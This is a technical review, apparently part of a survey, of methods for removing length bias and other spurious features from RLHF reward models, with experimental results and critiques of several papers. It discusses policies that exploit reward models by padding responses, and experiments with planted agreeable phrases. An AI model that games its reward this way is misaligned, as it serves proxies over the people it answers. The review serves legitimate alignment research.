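| Win rate against ordinary PPO | – | 57% | 44% |

Some loss of accuracy is inevitable because length helps predict these labels. But on WebGPT, the balanced model did worse than always picking the longer response, which is right 55.7% of the time. Equalizing the total number of pairs where the longer response was preferred and pairs where the shorter one was would remove only about 11% of the data, though matching bin by bin can remove more. The smaller training set is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, and the ordinary model had probably learned little besides length.

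Balancing worked best on Stack, the dataset of technical questions. There, PPO with the balanced reward model shortened the policy's responses from 203 tokens to 148, and the policy still beat the one trained with the ordinary reward model. The win is more convincing because the judges were language models that may favor longer responses.

The correlation hardly changed on RLCD, the dialogues with machine-generated preferences. Singhal and colleagues suspect that easy pairs, in which length predicts the preferred response, can still dominate training. Longer replies to these prompts may also contain more information, and a correlation measured on unedited responses can't separate the two explanations.

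They also tried a filter that ignores length and keeps the roughly 50% of pairs on which an earlier reward model was least confident. The correlation fell only to 0.67, 0.31 and 0.57 on the three datasets, and accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points. Adding pairs that match responses from different prompts was their only change to the reward models that did not reduce accuracy.

Bu and colleagues repeated the balancing on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B, a chatbot derived from Llama 2. The reward model lost accuracy, and its correlation with length fell from 0.51 to −0.11. Responses averaged 198 tokens before PPO, 125 after PPO with the balanced reward model, and 261 after PPO with the ordinary one. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained with the balanced reward model won 25% of comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary one, tied 30% and lost 45%. On questions where people had chosen the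 shorter response, the two policies were nearly even, with the first winning 30% and losing 34%.

The effect of balancing on accuracy depended on the test data. On dialogues from HH-RLHF, the balanced model was about as accurate as the ordinary one (63.3% against 63.4%), while its correlation with length fell from 0.66 to 0.32. On Stack, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 54.2%.

In both studies, the balanced WebGPT reward models slightly favored shorter responses. We would expect this if longer WebGPT answers win partly because they are better and the labels are noisy. The longer response wins 55.7% of pairs, so balancing lowers its score by log(55.7/44.3) = 0.23 points. But the correlations are small and could have other causes, and GPT-4o may have rated the balanced policy lower only because its responses were shorter.

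### Filters that create a length imbalance

Filtering preference pairs for a purpose other than controlling length can still change how often longer responses win. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) compares methods that estimate how useful each training example is and keep only the best. In the full pool of human preference pairs, the shorter response won 40.3% of the time. Among the top 10% of pairs according to TracIn, which scores examples by tracing their effect on the model during training, it won 80.6%. The figure was 57.2% for influence functions and 45.3% for TRAK, two other such methods, and 39.9% for a random selection.

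A reward model could reach about 80% accuracy on the TracIn selection by always picking the shorter response. The study didn't measure whether its trained models rely on length in this way. Still, developers who balance a dataset should do so after any other filtering, since a later filter can undo the balance.

### Weights learned from a benchmark

Balancing can't correct labelers' bias because it uses only lengths and labels. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) also reweights existing pairs, but it derives the weights from RM-Bench, a benchmark with known correct answers. A language model rewrote the benchmark's correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has a more elaborate style than the incorrect one in Easy comparisons, the same style in Normal comparisons, and a plainer style in Hard comparisons.

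They first train a reward model on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork dataset, then sample many slightly altered versions of it that still fit the data. A training pair gets more weight if the versions that fit it better also tend to do better on Hard comparisons and worse on Easy ones, and less weight if the pattern is reversed. About 5% of the weights are negative, and the method swaps the labels of those pairs, which balancing never does. They then train a new model on the reweighted data.

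| Accuracy | Ordinary | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The gain on Hard comes partly from fitting the test, since the weights come from RM-Bench itself. RewardBench 2 is a better check, although Wang, Donoway and Murfet also consulted it when choosing their settings. When they tried weights based only on length, the correction went so far that Hard accuracy exceeded Easy accuracy, and it lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more than their own weights did. Information about correctness therefore seems to have helped beyond what length alone could do.

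As a side effect, the reweighting reduced accuracy on the Easy comparisons from 96.3% to 52.2% for safety prompts that a model should answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response is a short refusal. These pairs teach a model not to refuse harmless requests, but they also look like evidence that longer responses are preferred.

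On chat prompts, the reweighted model's accuracy was 65.5% on Easy, 74.3% on Normal and 65.9% on Hard. If style had no influence, and the rewriting left the content unchanged, all three figures should be about the same. The model probably still favors the elaborate style on some prompts and the plain style on others, and the two effects cancel in the averages, leaving Easy and Hard accuracy almost equal.

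## Penalizing a reward model for depending on length

Balancing changes how much each preference pair counts. A developer can instead keep the pairs as they are and add a term to the training loss that grows as the reward becomes more dependent on length:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \cdot (\text{dependence of the reward on length})$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. As $\lambda$ grows, the model depends less on length but fits the labels less closely. The methods below differ mainly in how they measure dependence.

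### Removing the correlation with length

The simplest measure is the Pearson correlation $\rho$, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how well a straight line describes the relationship between two quantities. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used it in *ODIN*, a reward model with two outputs, or "heads", that read the same internal representation. One head gives a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict the labels, and the loss has two extra terms:

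$$\lambda_L\big(|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})\big) + \lambda_O\,|w_Q \cdot w_L|$$

The first term pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward 0 and the length score's correlation toward 1. The second keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they use different directions in the representation. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only the quality score for reinforcement learning.

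The length head helps when the labelers are biased. In dataset 2, the hypothetical set of pairs in which labelers wrongly chose the longer response 100 times, a model with a single score can fit those 100 labels only by rewarding length. With two heads, the length score can account for them while the quality score follows content. In dataset 1, where the longer response really is better in 600 of 1,000 pairs, using two heads removes some real quality from the quality score, because a correct score correlates with length.

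Zero correlation doesn't mean the reward is independent of length, either. Suppose responses have 100, 200 or 300 words, equally often, and a reward adds one point at 200 words and nothing at 100 or 300. The rise from 100 to 200 cancels the fall from 200 to 300, so the correlation is zero. But a policy trained on this reward would learn to write 200-word responses whatever the question, much like the policies that Singhal and colleagues trained to hit a target length.

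### Comparing rewards across length bins

Wang and colleagues compare whole distributions of rewards instead. Their causal reward model (CRM) sorts responses into length bins and measures how far apart the rewards in every two bins are, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two bins $P$ and $Q$, the squared MMD is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(a, a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b, b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a, b)]$$

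where $a$ and $a'$ are random rewards from $P$, and $b$ and $b'$ are random rewards from $Q$. The kernel $k$ measures how similar two numbers are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, which is 1 for equal rewards and falls toward 0 as they move apart. If rewards within a bin resemble each other more than they resemble rewards in the other bin, the MMD is positive. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

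In the example with a bonus at 200 words, suppose the bonus is the whole reward. The 100-word and 200-word bins then have rewards of 0 and 1, and the squared MMD between them is 1 + 1 − 2(0.61) = 0.79. The squared MMD between the 200-word and 300-word bins is also 0.79. So this penalty is positive even though the correlation is zero.

The full training loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r), P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

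where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. This is the marginal variant, which Wang and colleagues call unconditional. They also test the conditional variant, which treats chosen and rejected responses separately. The same idea extends to DPO, where the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ takes the place of the reward.

Besides affecting precision, the number of bins can change the strength of the penalty, because the loss sums over all pairs of bins without averaging. Ten bins form 45 pairs and thirty form 435, so the penalty can be much stronger with thirty bins at the same $\lambda$. More bins also mean fewer responses in each. The length experiment used batches of 128 preference pairs, or 256 responses, so thirty bins would hold eight or nine responses each on average. In the conditional variant they would hold about four, which is very few for estimating a distribution.

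The paper is also inconsistent about what it penalizes. It first describes a penalty on differences in the model's internal representations across bins, but its loss formula compares rewards. Matching the representations would be much stricter, since a representation can contain information about length that the final score doesn't use.

### A planted phrase

The most striking result concerns a phrase rather than length, and comes from the artificial dataset described earlier, in which the chosen response usually opens with "Yes, you are right." Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the chosen responses, which already taught it to use the phrase. They then trained reward models on the pairs, ran PPO, and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt.

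| Reward model | Rate of the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

It makes sense that the conditional variant did best. The experimenters placed the phrase according to the label, so 80% of responses with the phrase are chosen, compared with 20% of those without it. A reward of 1 for chosen responses and 0 for rejected ones would therefore average 0.8 with the phrase and 0.2 without it. As in dataset 1, the marginal penalty pushes these averages together, while the conditional penalty does not.

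It is unclear what the percentages measure. The paper describes checking whether *any* of the 50 responses to a prompt contained the phrase, but elsewhere describes counting the prompts for which *all* 50 did. If every response had the same independent probability of containing the phrase, the "any" reading would mean that the ordinary model used it in 5% of its responses and the conditional model in 0.4%. On the "all" reading, the figures would be 99.8% and 97%. These conversions are rough because prompts differ. On the first reading, the conditional model uses an already rare phrase even less often, but on the second, it could use the phrase almost as often as the ordinary model does.

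The test also has little to do with sycophancy in the usual sense, because the user's suggested answer is correct in every prompt, so "Yes, you are right." is true. A model that stops saying it has dropped a stock phrase but might still agree with a user who is wrong. Wang and colleagues report only how often the phrase appears, not whether the answers that follow are correct.

### Length, film reviews and demographic groups

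For length, Wang and colleagues trained on preference pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. They tried 10, 20 and 30 bins, five values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100 and four KL weights, which makes 60 settings. They tried a similar number, 56, for the baseline, which was an ordinary reward model with a fixed penalty per token.

Both variants did better than this baseline, but the results appear only as plots. The plotted score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses against the starting model. A policy that wins 60% of comparisons and loses 40% therefore scores 70, and differences look twice as large as in an ordinary win rate.

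Reward models also ranked 50 responses to each prompt. As $\lambda$ increased, shorter responses moved up the ranking. This confirms that the penalty shifts the model's scores toward shorter responses, but not that the shift is the right size, since a model that had overcorrected and scored responses lower for being long would produce the same pattern.

A third experiment turned sentiment classification into preference data. The prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative, the chosen response is the right word, and the rejected response is the wrong one. Wang and colleagues filtered the reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. A model can then learn to associate food with "positive". The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset. Bias is how strongly, on average, a concept's presence pushes the model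 toward answering "positive" or "negative", and 0 is ideal.

| | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, ordinary | 13.9 | 18.2 | 9.9 |
| Bias, marginal | 3.8 | 11.7 | 2.3 |
| Bias, conditional | 0.6 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy with concept present, ordinary | 70.1% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Accuracy with concept present, marginal | 97.7% | 88.0% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy with concept present, conditional | 98.6% | 57.6% | 82.4% |

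On the Yelp restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty nearly eliminated the bias and raised accuracy by 28 points. On the IMDB film reviews, it reduced the bias by about two thirds but made the classifier much less accurate. For reviews that mention music, accuracy fell from 73.98% to 55.73%. A classifier that guessed at random would have no bias, so a low bias score means little when accuracy is this close to 50%.

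The marginal penalty should work poorly here because each review appears with both answers, "positive" and "negative". A biased reward that always prefers "positive" for reviews mentioning food gives each of those reviews one high score and one low score, and so does a correct reward. If the bins separate reviews by concept, the marginal penalty is therefore about the same for both rewards. The conditional penalty can differ between them, because the biased reward gives the chosen answer a low score whenever a negative review mentions food. This fits the larger drop in bias with the conditional penalty, but it doesn't explain why the marginal penalty also reduced bias.

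The order reversed in the last experiment, on demographic discrimination, where the marginal penalty reduced average bias more than the conditional one. Wang and colleagues took 35,567 HH-RLHF examples that mention age, gender or race and sorted them into 60 demographic bins. They then asked the resulting policies yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether a patient should get priority for a transplant, and estimated how much the answers depended on demographics. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal penalty. But when a name was the only clue to the person's gender, the policy trained with the conditional penalty was more biased than the one trained with the ordinary reward model (0.264 against 0.181).

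Neither variant is better on all these tests. A developer who picks one because it did better on the planted phrase could easily get the worse one for another feature.

### Hiding which response is longer

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, measure dependence with mutual information. The mutual information between two variables is the average reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other:

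$$I(A; B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(A, B)}{p(A)\,p(B)}\right]$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, the mutual information between which response is longer and the preference label is 0.02 nats. A model that only counts tokens can lower the training loss by the same amount.

Their method, DIR, aims to maximize the information that the predicted preference carries about the prompt and responses, minus $\lambda$ times the information it carries about a named feature $b$. The ordinary preference loss handles the first term. For the second, they add a small classifier to predict $b$ from the reward model's internal representation $H$. For length, $b$ records whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, and $H$ is the difference between the representations of the two responses.

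Training alternates between two steps:

1. The classifier learns to guess $b$ from $H$ as well as it can.
2. The reward model learns to predict the labels while making the classifier's guesses less informative.

The penalty in the second step is an estimate of an upper bound on the mutual information:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \Big[\log q(b_i \mid H_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j \mid H_i)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the classifier's probability and $B$ is the number of pairs in the batch. The first term is high when the classifier gives a pair's true length order a high probability. The second averages the same quantity over the length orders of all pairs in the batch. Suppose the chosen response is longer in half the pairs. If the classifier always gives the correct order a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.10. If it always gives both orders a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0. The published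 formula has a minus sign in front, which would train the reward model to reveal length rather than hide it. Since the correlation with length fell in the experiments, this is probably a misprint.

The stated goal is marginal independence, meaning that the predicted preference should carry no information about length. But the training always places the chosen response first, so the classifier only compares chosen with rejected, and the penalty behaves like a conditional one. In dataset 1, a correct reward can put the chosen response ahead by the same margin whether or not it is longer, so the margin carries no information about $b$. In dataset 2, a correct reward puts the chosen response behind in 100 pairs, and the chosen response is longer in all of them.

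Mutual information covers nonlinear relationships, which is why Li and colleagues present it as an advance over correlation, but DIR has less of this advantage when $b$ is only "longer" or "shorter". In the example of a reward with a bonus at 200 words, the bonus puts the longer response a point ahead when the lengths are 100 and 200, a point behind when they are 200 and 300, and level when they are 100 and 300. If these pairs are equally common and content is unrelated to length, the bonus carries no information about which response is longer. A representation could therefore keep the bonus without any penalty from DIR, whereas MMD across bins would penalize it.

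They also wrongly criticize CRM for matching the reward distributions of chosen and rejected responses, which would destroy a reward model. CRM matches distributions across values of the spurious feature, and even its conditional variant never compares chosen responses with rejected ones. They did not test CRM, whose code was not public.

### What DIR changed

Li and colleagues trained reward models on the Skywork preference data, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In that data, the rejected responses average 707 tokens and the chosen ones 623, including the prompt. Even so, the ordinary model's reward correlated with length at 0.53 on the RM-Bench benchmark. DIR had the lowest correlation of the methods they tested, but it was still 0.47.

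They then ran PPO with each reward model and tested the policies on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. With DIR, average accuracy rose from 62.8% before PPO to 66.2%. With a reward model based on the method of Bu and colleagues, which penalizes correlation with length, it reached 63.9%.

About three quarters of DIR's gain comes from one benchmark, TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Most of the other reward models also raised accuracy there to about 50%, so much of that gain probably didn't come from removing length bias. On the other eight benchmarks, DIR improved on the starting model by an average of 0.9 points. The instruction-following results are more encouraging. DIR raised accuracy on IFEval from 72.8% to 78.0%, while Bu and colleagues' method reached 73.6%.

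The policy trained with DIR also wrote shorter responses, averaging 679 tokens on the ArenaHard benchmark, against 722 for the policy trained with Bu and colleagues' method and 754 for the starting model. On AlpacaEval, Li and colleagues report both an ordinary win rate against a version of GPT-4 and a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for differences in response length. DIR's win rate was 31.3% before the adjustment and 19.7% after it. The Skywork reward model came second on both, with 29.4% and 13.2%. DIR's lead is larger after the adjustment, but its own win rate falls by more than a third, so length probably still contributed to many of its wins.

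DIR can handle other features if someone labels them. In one test, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the pairs in a dataset, placing it in the chosen response 70% of the time. They then added the phrase to the rejected responses in a test set. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 86.4% on the unaltered test pairs to 79.7% on the altered ones, while the DIR model's fell from 87.2% to 86.2%. This is a better test than counting how often a policy uses the phrase, because it checks whether the phrase makes the reward model prefer a worse response.

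Another test planted training pairs that falsely favored formatted responses, with 0.7% of all pairs favoring bold text and 1.4% favoring lists. The ordinary model then preferred the bold version of a response 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. So few pairs probably had such a large effect because some of them contained identical text with and without formatting, so only the formatting could explain the label. DIR brought both rates close to 50%. It also raised three of the four scores on the RewardBench benchmark, but lowered the fourth from 98.3% to 93.0%.

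Deleting the false pairs also brought the preference for formatting to about 50%, but it lowered all four RewardBench scores by about 4 to 8 points. Removing 2% of the data, all of it misleading, shouldn't do that much harm. Some of these differences, including the ones that favor DIR, may therefore be due to chance variation between training runs.

### Dividing the representation in two

Unlike CRM and DIR, Yang and colleagues' CausalRM doesn't need someone to name the spurious feature. It divides the reward model's representation of a response into a causal part $z^c$, with 128 numbers, and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$, with 512. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $z^c$, so $z^{nc}$ can't affect it directly.

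Four kinds of training terms determine what goes where:

- The ordinary preference loss makes $z^c$ predict the labels.
- A KL penalty on each part limits how much information it can hold.
- A reconstruction term requires the two parts together to reproduce the original representation, which discourages the model from discarding information altogether.
- An adversary tries to predict the labels from $z^{nc}$, while the encoder that produces $z^{nc}$ learns to make it fail.

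For the last term, Yang and colleagues use gradient reversal. The adversary's updates reduce its prediction error, but the gradient's sign flips before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder changes in the direction that increases the error.

This loss does not encourage the model to put length in $z^{nc}$. If length predicts the labels, the preference loss favors keeping it in $z^c$, and so does the adversarial term, which removes from $z^{nc}$ whatever predicts the labels. The features left in $z^{nc}$ will tend to be those that don't help predict the labels, which a reward model would be unlikely to use anyway. The loss therefore wouldn't stop a model from using length to fit the biased labels in dataset 2. The limit on the information in $z^c$ may remove a weak predictor, but it would do so whether or not the predictor was spurious.

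The experiments are nonetheless fairly good. Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM on math problems, where the chosen solution is correct and the rejected one is wrong, and on dialogues from HH-RLHF. They compared it with an ordinary reward model and with InfoRM, an earlier method that limits how much information the representation holds but doesn't divide it into parts.

| | Ordinary | InfoRM | CausalRM |
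|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy, math | 67.9% | 66.1% | 70.1% |
| Reward accuracy, math from other datasets | 83.0% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Reward accuracy, dialogue | 70.6% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| Reward accuracy, dialogue from other datasets | 59.7% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Policy's math accuracy after PPO | 67.8% | 48.0% | 74.0% |

InfoRM's poor result after PPO is partly a formatting failure. Its policy often stopped before putting the final answer in the required box, so the automatic grader couldn't find one. GoalRM, which learns representations by contrasting good responses with bad ones, is the fairest comparison. Its policy reached 72.5%, within 1.5 points of CausalRM. In dialogue, a language-model judge compared CausalRM's policy with the ordinary one and preferred CausalRM's in 54.8% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 12.1%, with the rest tied.

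To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped the chosen math solutions by length and compared the average reward in each group. For CausalRM, the averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03. The other reward models clearly favored shorter solutions. This is the reverse of the usual bias toward longer responses, so a penalty per token would have made it worse. Even when average reward doesn't vary with length, a model can still favor longer solutions on some prompts and shorter ones on others.

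They also planted a phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", in 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test set, each response had a 30% chance of getting the phrase. Compared with models trained on clean data, the ordinary model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, InfoRM's by 4.0 and CausalRM's by 1.7. Nothing in CausalRM's training marked the phrase as spurious, and the phrase predicted the labels well, so by the argument above it should have ended up in $z^c$. CausalRM's small drop is evidence that the method can work in practice. But InfoRM got about three quarters of the improvement without dividing the representation, so most of the benefit may come from limiting information rather than from separating causes.

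### Correcting a finished reward model

A developer who can't retrain a reward model can still adjust its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat the reward as a sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. They score a large set of responses, estimate the average reward at each length by smoothing over responses of similar length, and subtract that average:

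$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \hat{\mathbb{E}}[r \mid \text{length}(y)]$$

This removes the bonus at 200 words, because the smoothed average can follow a curve. It requires no labels and no access to the model's internals, and the developer can easily undo it.

Its weakness is that it assumes quality doesn't vary with length. In dataset 1, the correction would mistakenly lower the scores of longer responses by 0.2 points relative to shorter ones, as the marginal penalty can. The correction also depends on the responses used to estimate it. As a policy changes during training, its 300-word responses may become better or worse than those in the original sample.

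A fixed penalty per token is even cruder, because it doesn't adjust for how strongly the reward depends on length. Li and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001 points per token during PPO. Average accuracy on the nine benchmarks fell from 62.8% to 61.4%, and accuracy on grade-school math fell from 83.9% to 76.0%. Shortening a math solution can easily remove steps that the model needs to reach the answer.

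### Choosing a penalty and its weight

| Method | What it pushes toward zero | What someone must name |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Linear correlation between quality score and length | Length |
| CRM | Differences between reward distributions across bins | The feature and its bins |
| DIR | Information in the representation about the feature | The feature, labeled for each pair |
| CausalRM | Information about the labels in the part it doesn't use | Nothing |
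| Post-hoc calibration | Differences in average reward between lengths | Length |

A stricter measure of dependence isn't always better. Correlation doesn't detect the bonus at 200 words, but is easy to estimate from a small batch. MMD detects the bonus but needs enough responses in every bin. Removing length information from the representation can also remove content, since a model that can't identify the longer of two proofs may have trouble identifying the one with the extra step.

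Penalizing several features at once can also make each penalty less effective. Li and colleagues trained DIR with one classifier for length and another for a flattering phrase they had added to 40% of the pairs. With both penalties, the correlation between reward and length was 0.44, compared with 0.42 for the length penalty alone and 0.48 for the ordinary model. Accuracy on the test for the phrase was 85.6%, compared with 88.0% for the phrase penalty alone and 83.6% for the ordinary model. Both results were still better than the ordinary model's.

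The weight $\lambda$ matters at least as much as the choice of measure, as DIR's results on RM-Bench show most clearly. On this benchmark, a smaller gap between Easy and Hard accuracy means the reward model relies less on an elaborate style.

| | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues' method | 47.9% | 71.5% | 90.3% |
| DIR, $\lambda = 1$ | 47.9% | 73.6% | 88.9% |
| DIR, $\lambda = 10$ | 64.4% | 71.3% | 74.9% |

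At $\lambda = 1$, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard comparisons is 41 points, almost the same as for the method that penalizes only linear correlation. At $\lambda = 10$, the gap shrinks to 10 points. Accuracy rises slightly more on Hard comparisons than it falls on Easy ones, and it falls by 2 points on Normal comparisons.

The stronger penalty looks better on this benchmark, but Li and colleagues recommend $\lambda = 1$ because accuracy on RewardBench was highest there and dropped significantly at 10. The recommended setting leaves most of the model's reliance on style in place. The drop at 10 could mean that the penalty had begun to reduce the model's sensitivity to real quality, or that the better responses in RewardBench tend to have the style the penalty discourages. Distinguishing these explanations requires test pairs in which style and quality vary independently.

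## Separating prompt-dependent quality from prompt-independent artifacts

Most of the methods in the previous section can only correct a feature that someone has named, so a length penalty does nothing about emoji. Liu and colleagues avoid this limitation by using their prompt swap, described earlier as a test for bias, to create training data. When two answers to a question about repotting a cactus are paired with a question about the Roman Republic instead, they should get equal rewards, even if they differ in a way nobody thought to list.

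The swap targets artifacts, the properties that depend on the responses alone. Artifacts are not quite the same as what people mean by spurious features. Harmful content and bad grammar are artifacts because they are visible without the prompt, but a good reward should reflect them. Other features are spurious but depend on the prompt, so they are not artifacts. For example, we can't tell whether a response agrees with the user without knowing what the user claimed, and labelers may prefer longer responses only on essay prompts.

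### Fourteen new pairs for each old one

The method, RRM (short for "robust reward model"), builds extra training pairs from responses already in the dataset:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the original pairs.
2. Shuffle the dataset twice, which gives every example two random partners. The three examples together have six responses.
3. Pair up the six responses under the first example's prompt. This makes 15 pairs, of which one is the original and 14 are new.
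4. Label the new pairs by topic. Eight are relevance pairs, with one response that belongs to the prompt and one that doesn't, and the on-topic response wins. The other six are neutral pairs, in which neither response belongs to the prompt, and the label is a tie.
5. Run the ordinary model on a random half of the new pairs, and keep those where its predicted probability is at least 0.2 away from the label.
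6. Train a second reward model on the original pairs and the new ones that remain.

The filter in step 5 treats each label as a probability, 1 for the winner or 0.5 for a tie. It drops a relevance pair if the ordinary model already gives the on-topic response a probability above 0.8, and a neutral pair if the model's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Liu and colleagues added the filter because most of the new pairs would be too easy to teach the model anything. Their 700,000 original pairs produced 9.8 million new ones. About 1.7 million of the 4.9 million in the random half passed the filter, and adding these to the original pairs gave 2.4 million training pairs.

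In the relevance pairs, even a rejected response is labeled as better than a response written for a different prompt. Liu and colleagues reason that a language model usually wrote the rejected response for the given prompt, so it should at least be acceptable.

Here is a tiny dataset with invented lengths, in words:

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At what temperature does water boil? | 20 | 60 |
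| How do I repot a cactus? | 150 | 100 |
| Why did the Roman Republic fall? | 300 | 200 |

For the question about water, each of the two on-topic responses beats all four responses about cacti and Rome. The shorter response wins in all eight of these relevance pairs. The four off-topic responses tie with one another in the six neutral pairs, so the 300-word essay does no better than the 100-word note on cacti.

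For the question about Rome, the on-topic responses are the two longest, and the longer response wins all eight relevance pairs. For the question about cacti, the longer response wins four of eight. Across all three prompts, the longer response wins 12 of 24 pairs.

In a large dataset, every response is preferred in four relevance pairs under its own prompt and rejected in four under the prompts of the examples it was shuffled next to. The preferred and rejected responses are therefore the same set of texts, so they have the same average length, the same amount of bold type and the same share of any opening phrase. RRM balances all these features without measuring any of them, whereas balancing by groups runs out of data after a handful of features.

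### What the added pairs can't rule out

Liu and colleagues derive the new pairs from their causal graph. Let $A$ be the artifact, $S$ the contextual signal (how much better one response serves the prompt), $L$ the label, and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ the responses. If the graph has no arrow from $A$ to $L$, d-separation gives two independences:

$$A \perp L \mid (Y_1, Y_2) \qquad\qquad A \perp L \mid S$$

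The first independence suggests keeping the two responses and changing the prompt. The second suggests keeping a prompt and its on-topic winner and changing the losing response. Liu and colleagues then claim, in their Proposition 3.2, that training on the original and added pairs leaves no arrow from $A$ to $L$. They argue by contradiction that such an arrow would make the two independences fail, which would conflict with how they constructed the new pairs.

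The first independence can't show whether labelers are biased toward length, because it holds even if they are heavily biased. Once we know both responses, we know how many words each has, and a fixed number can't be associated with anything. Under the rules of d-separation, an arrow from $A$ to $L$ implies dependence only if we assume faithfulness, which fails when one variable completely determines another.

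The second independence rules out a direct preference for length. However, the new pairs cover only two extremes. In a relevance pair, one response serves the prompt far better than the other, and in a neutral pair, neither serves it better. Only the original pairs contain two on-topic responses, and in those pairs the association between length and label is unchanged.

A reward model can therefore fit every new pair and still favor length among on-topic responses. Suppose a model scores every off-topic response 0 and every on-topic response 10 plus one point per 100 words. In each relevance pair, it gives the on-topic response a probability above 0.9999 of being preferred, and in each neutral pair, it gives both responses a probability of exactly 0.5. Between two on-topic responses, it always scores the longer one higher. A policy produces mostly on-topic responses, so training it against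 this reward would still teach it to pad them.

The filter wouldn't help either. If the ordinary model from step 1 already scored responses this way, its predictions for the new pairs would all be almost perfect. The filter would then discard all of those pairs, and the second model would train only on the original data.

Dataset 2, the hypothetical set in which labelers wrongly chose the longer response in 100 of 1,000 pairs, has the same problem. RRM would add up to 14,000 pairs, but it wouldn't change or remove any of those 100 labels. A model can still lower its loss by using length to break ties between relevant responses.

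Proposition 3.2 therefore doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone. The method could still work because of how neural networks learn. The neutral pairs contradict the simple rule "longer is better." The rule "longer is better if the response is on topic" fits all the data, but it is more complicated, so a model may not learn it or may rely on it less. This is a reasonable guess about training, but only an experiment can test it.

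### How much of the balancing comes from the filter

Before filtering, the new pairs would dilute the length imbalance without reversing it. The longer response wins about 60% of the 700,000 original pairs and should win half of the 5.6 million relevance pairs, so it would win about 51% overall. Winners would still be slightly longer than losers on average, because the original winners are longer and the relevance pairs have no average length difference.

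In Liu and colleagues' histograms of the final training data, the chosen responses are shorter on average than the rejected ones. Random shuffling can't produce this difference, so the filter probably did.

Suppose the ordinary model adds 2 points to a response's score for being on topic and 1 point for being longer. When the on-topic response is also the longer one, it leads by 3 points and the model gives it a 0.95 probability of being preferred, which is close enough to the label that the filter drops the pair. When the on-topic response is shorter, it leads by only 1 point and its probability is 0.73, so the filter keeps the pair. Among pairs that differ in relevance, the filter therefore keeps only those in which the shorter response is preferred and the model's length bias favors the wrong one.

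On this account, the causal graph supplies a large pool of pairs with plausible labels, and the filter selects the ones that counteract the length bias. The filter would also counteract any other artifact the first model had learned, so RRM would keep its main advantage of not needing a list of artifacts. But the strength of the correction would depend on the 0.2 threshold and the first model's errors, neither of which comes from the graph. The correction could also go too far, since "shorter is better" helps predict the labels of the relevance pairs that pass the filter. This is an inference from the histograms. A run with the same number of unfiltered pairs would test it, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

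### Shorter responses that win more often

Liu and colleagues trained both reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter chatbot from Google. Average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 80.61% with the ordinary model to 84.15% with RRM. The largest gain was on Chat Hard, a set of difficult conversations, from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in math and coding, where answers are objectively right or wrong.

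The effect on length was larger. The reward models picked the best of 64 responses from Gemma-2-9b-it and labeled training data for DPO. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations.

| | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Mean characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, ordinary model | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 | – |
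| Best of 64, RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 | – |
| DPO, ordinary model | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
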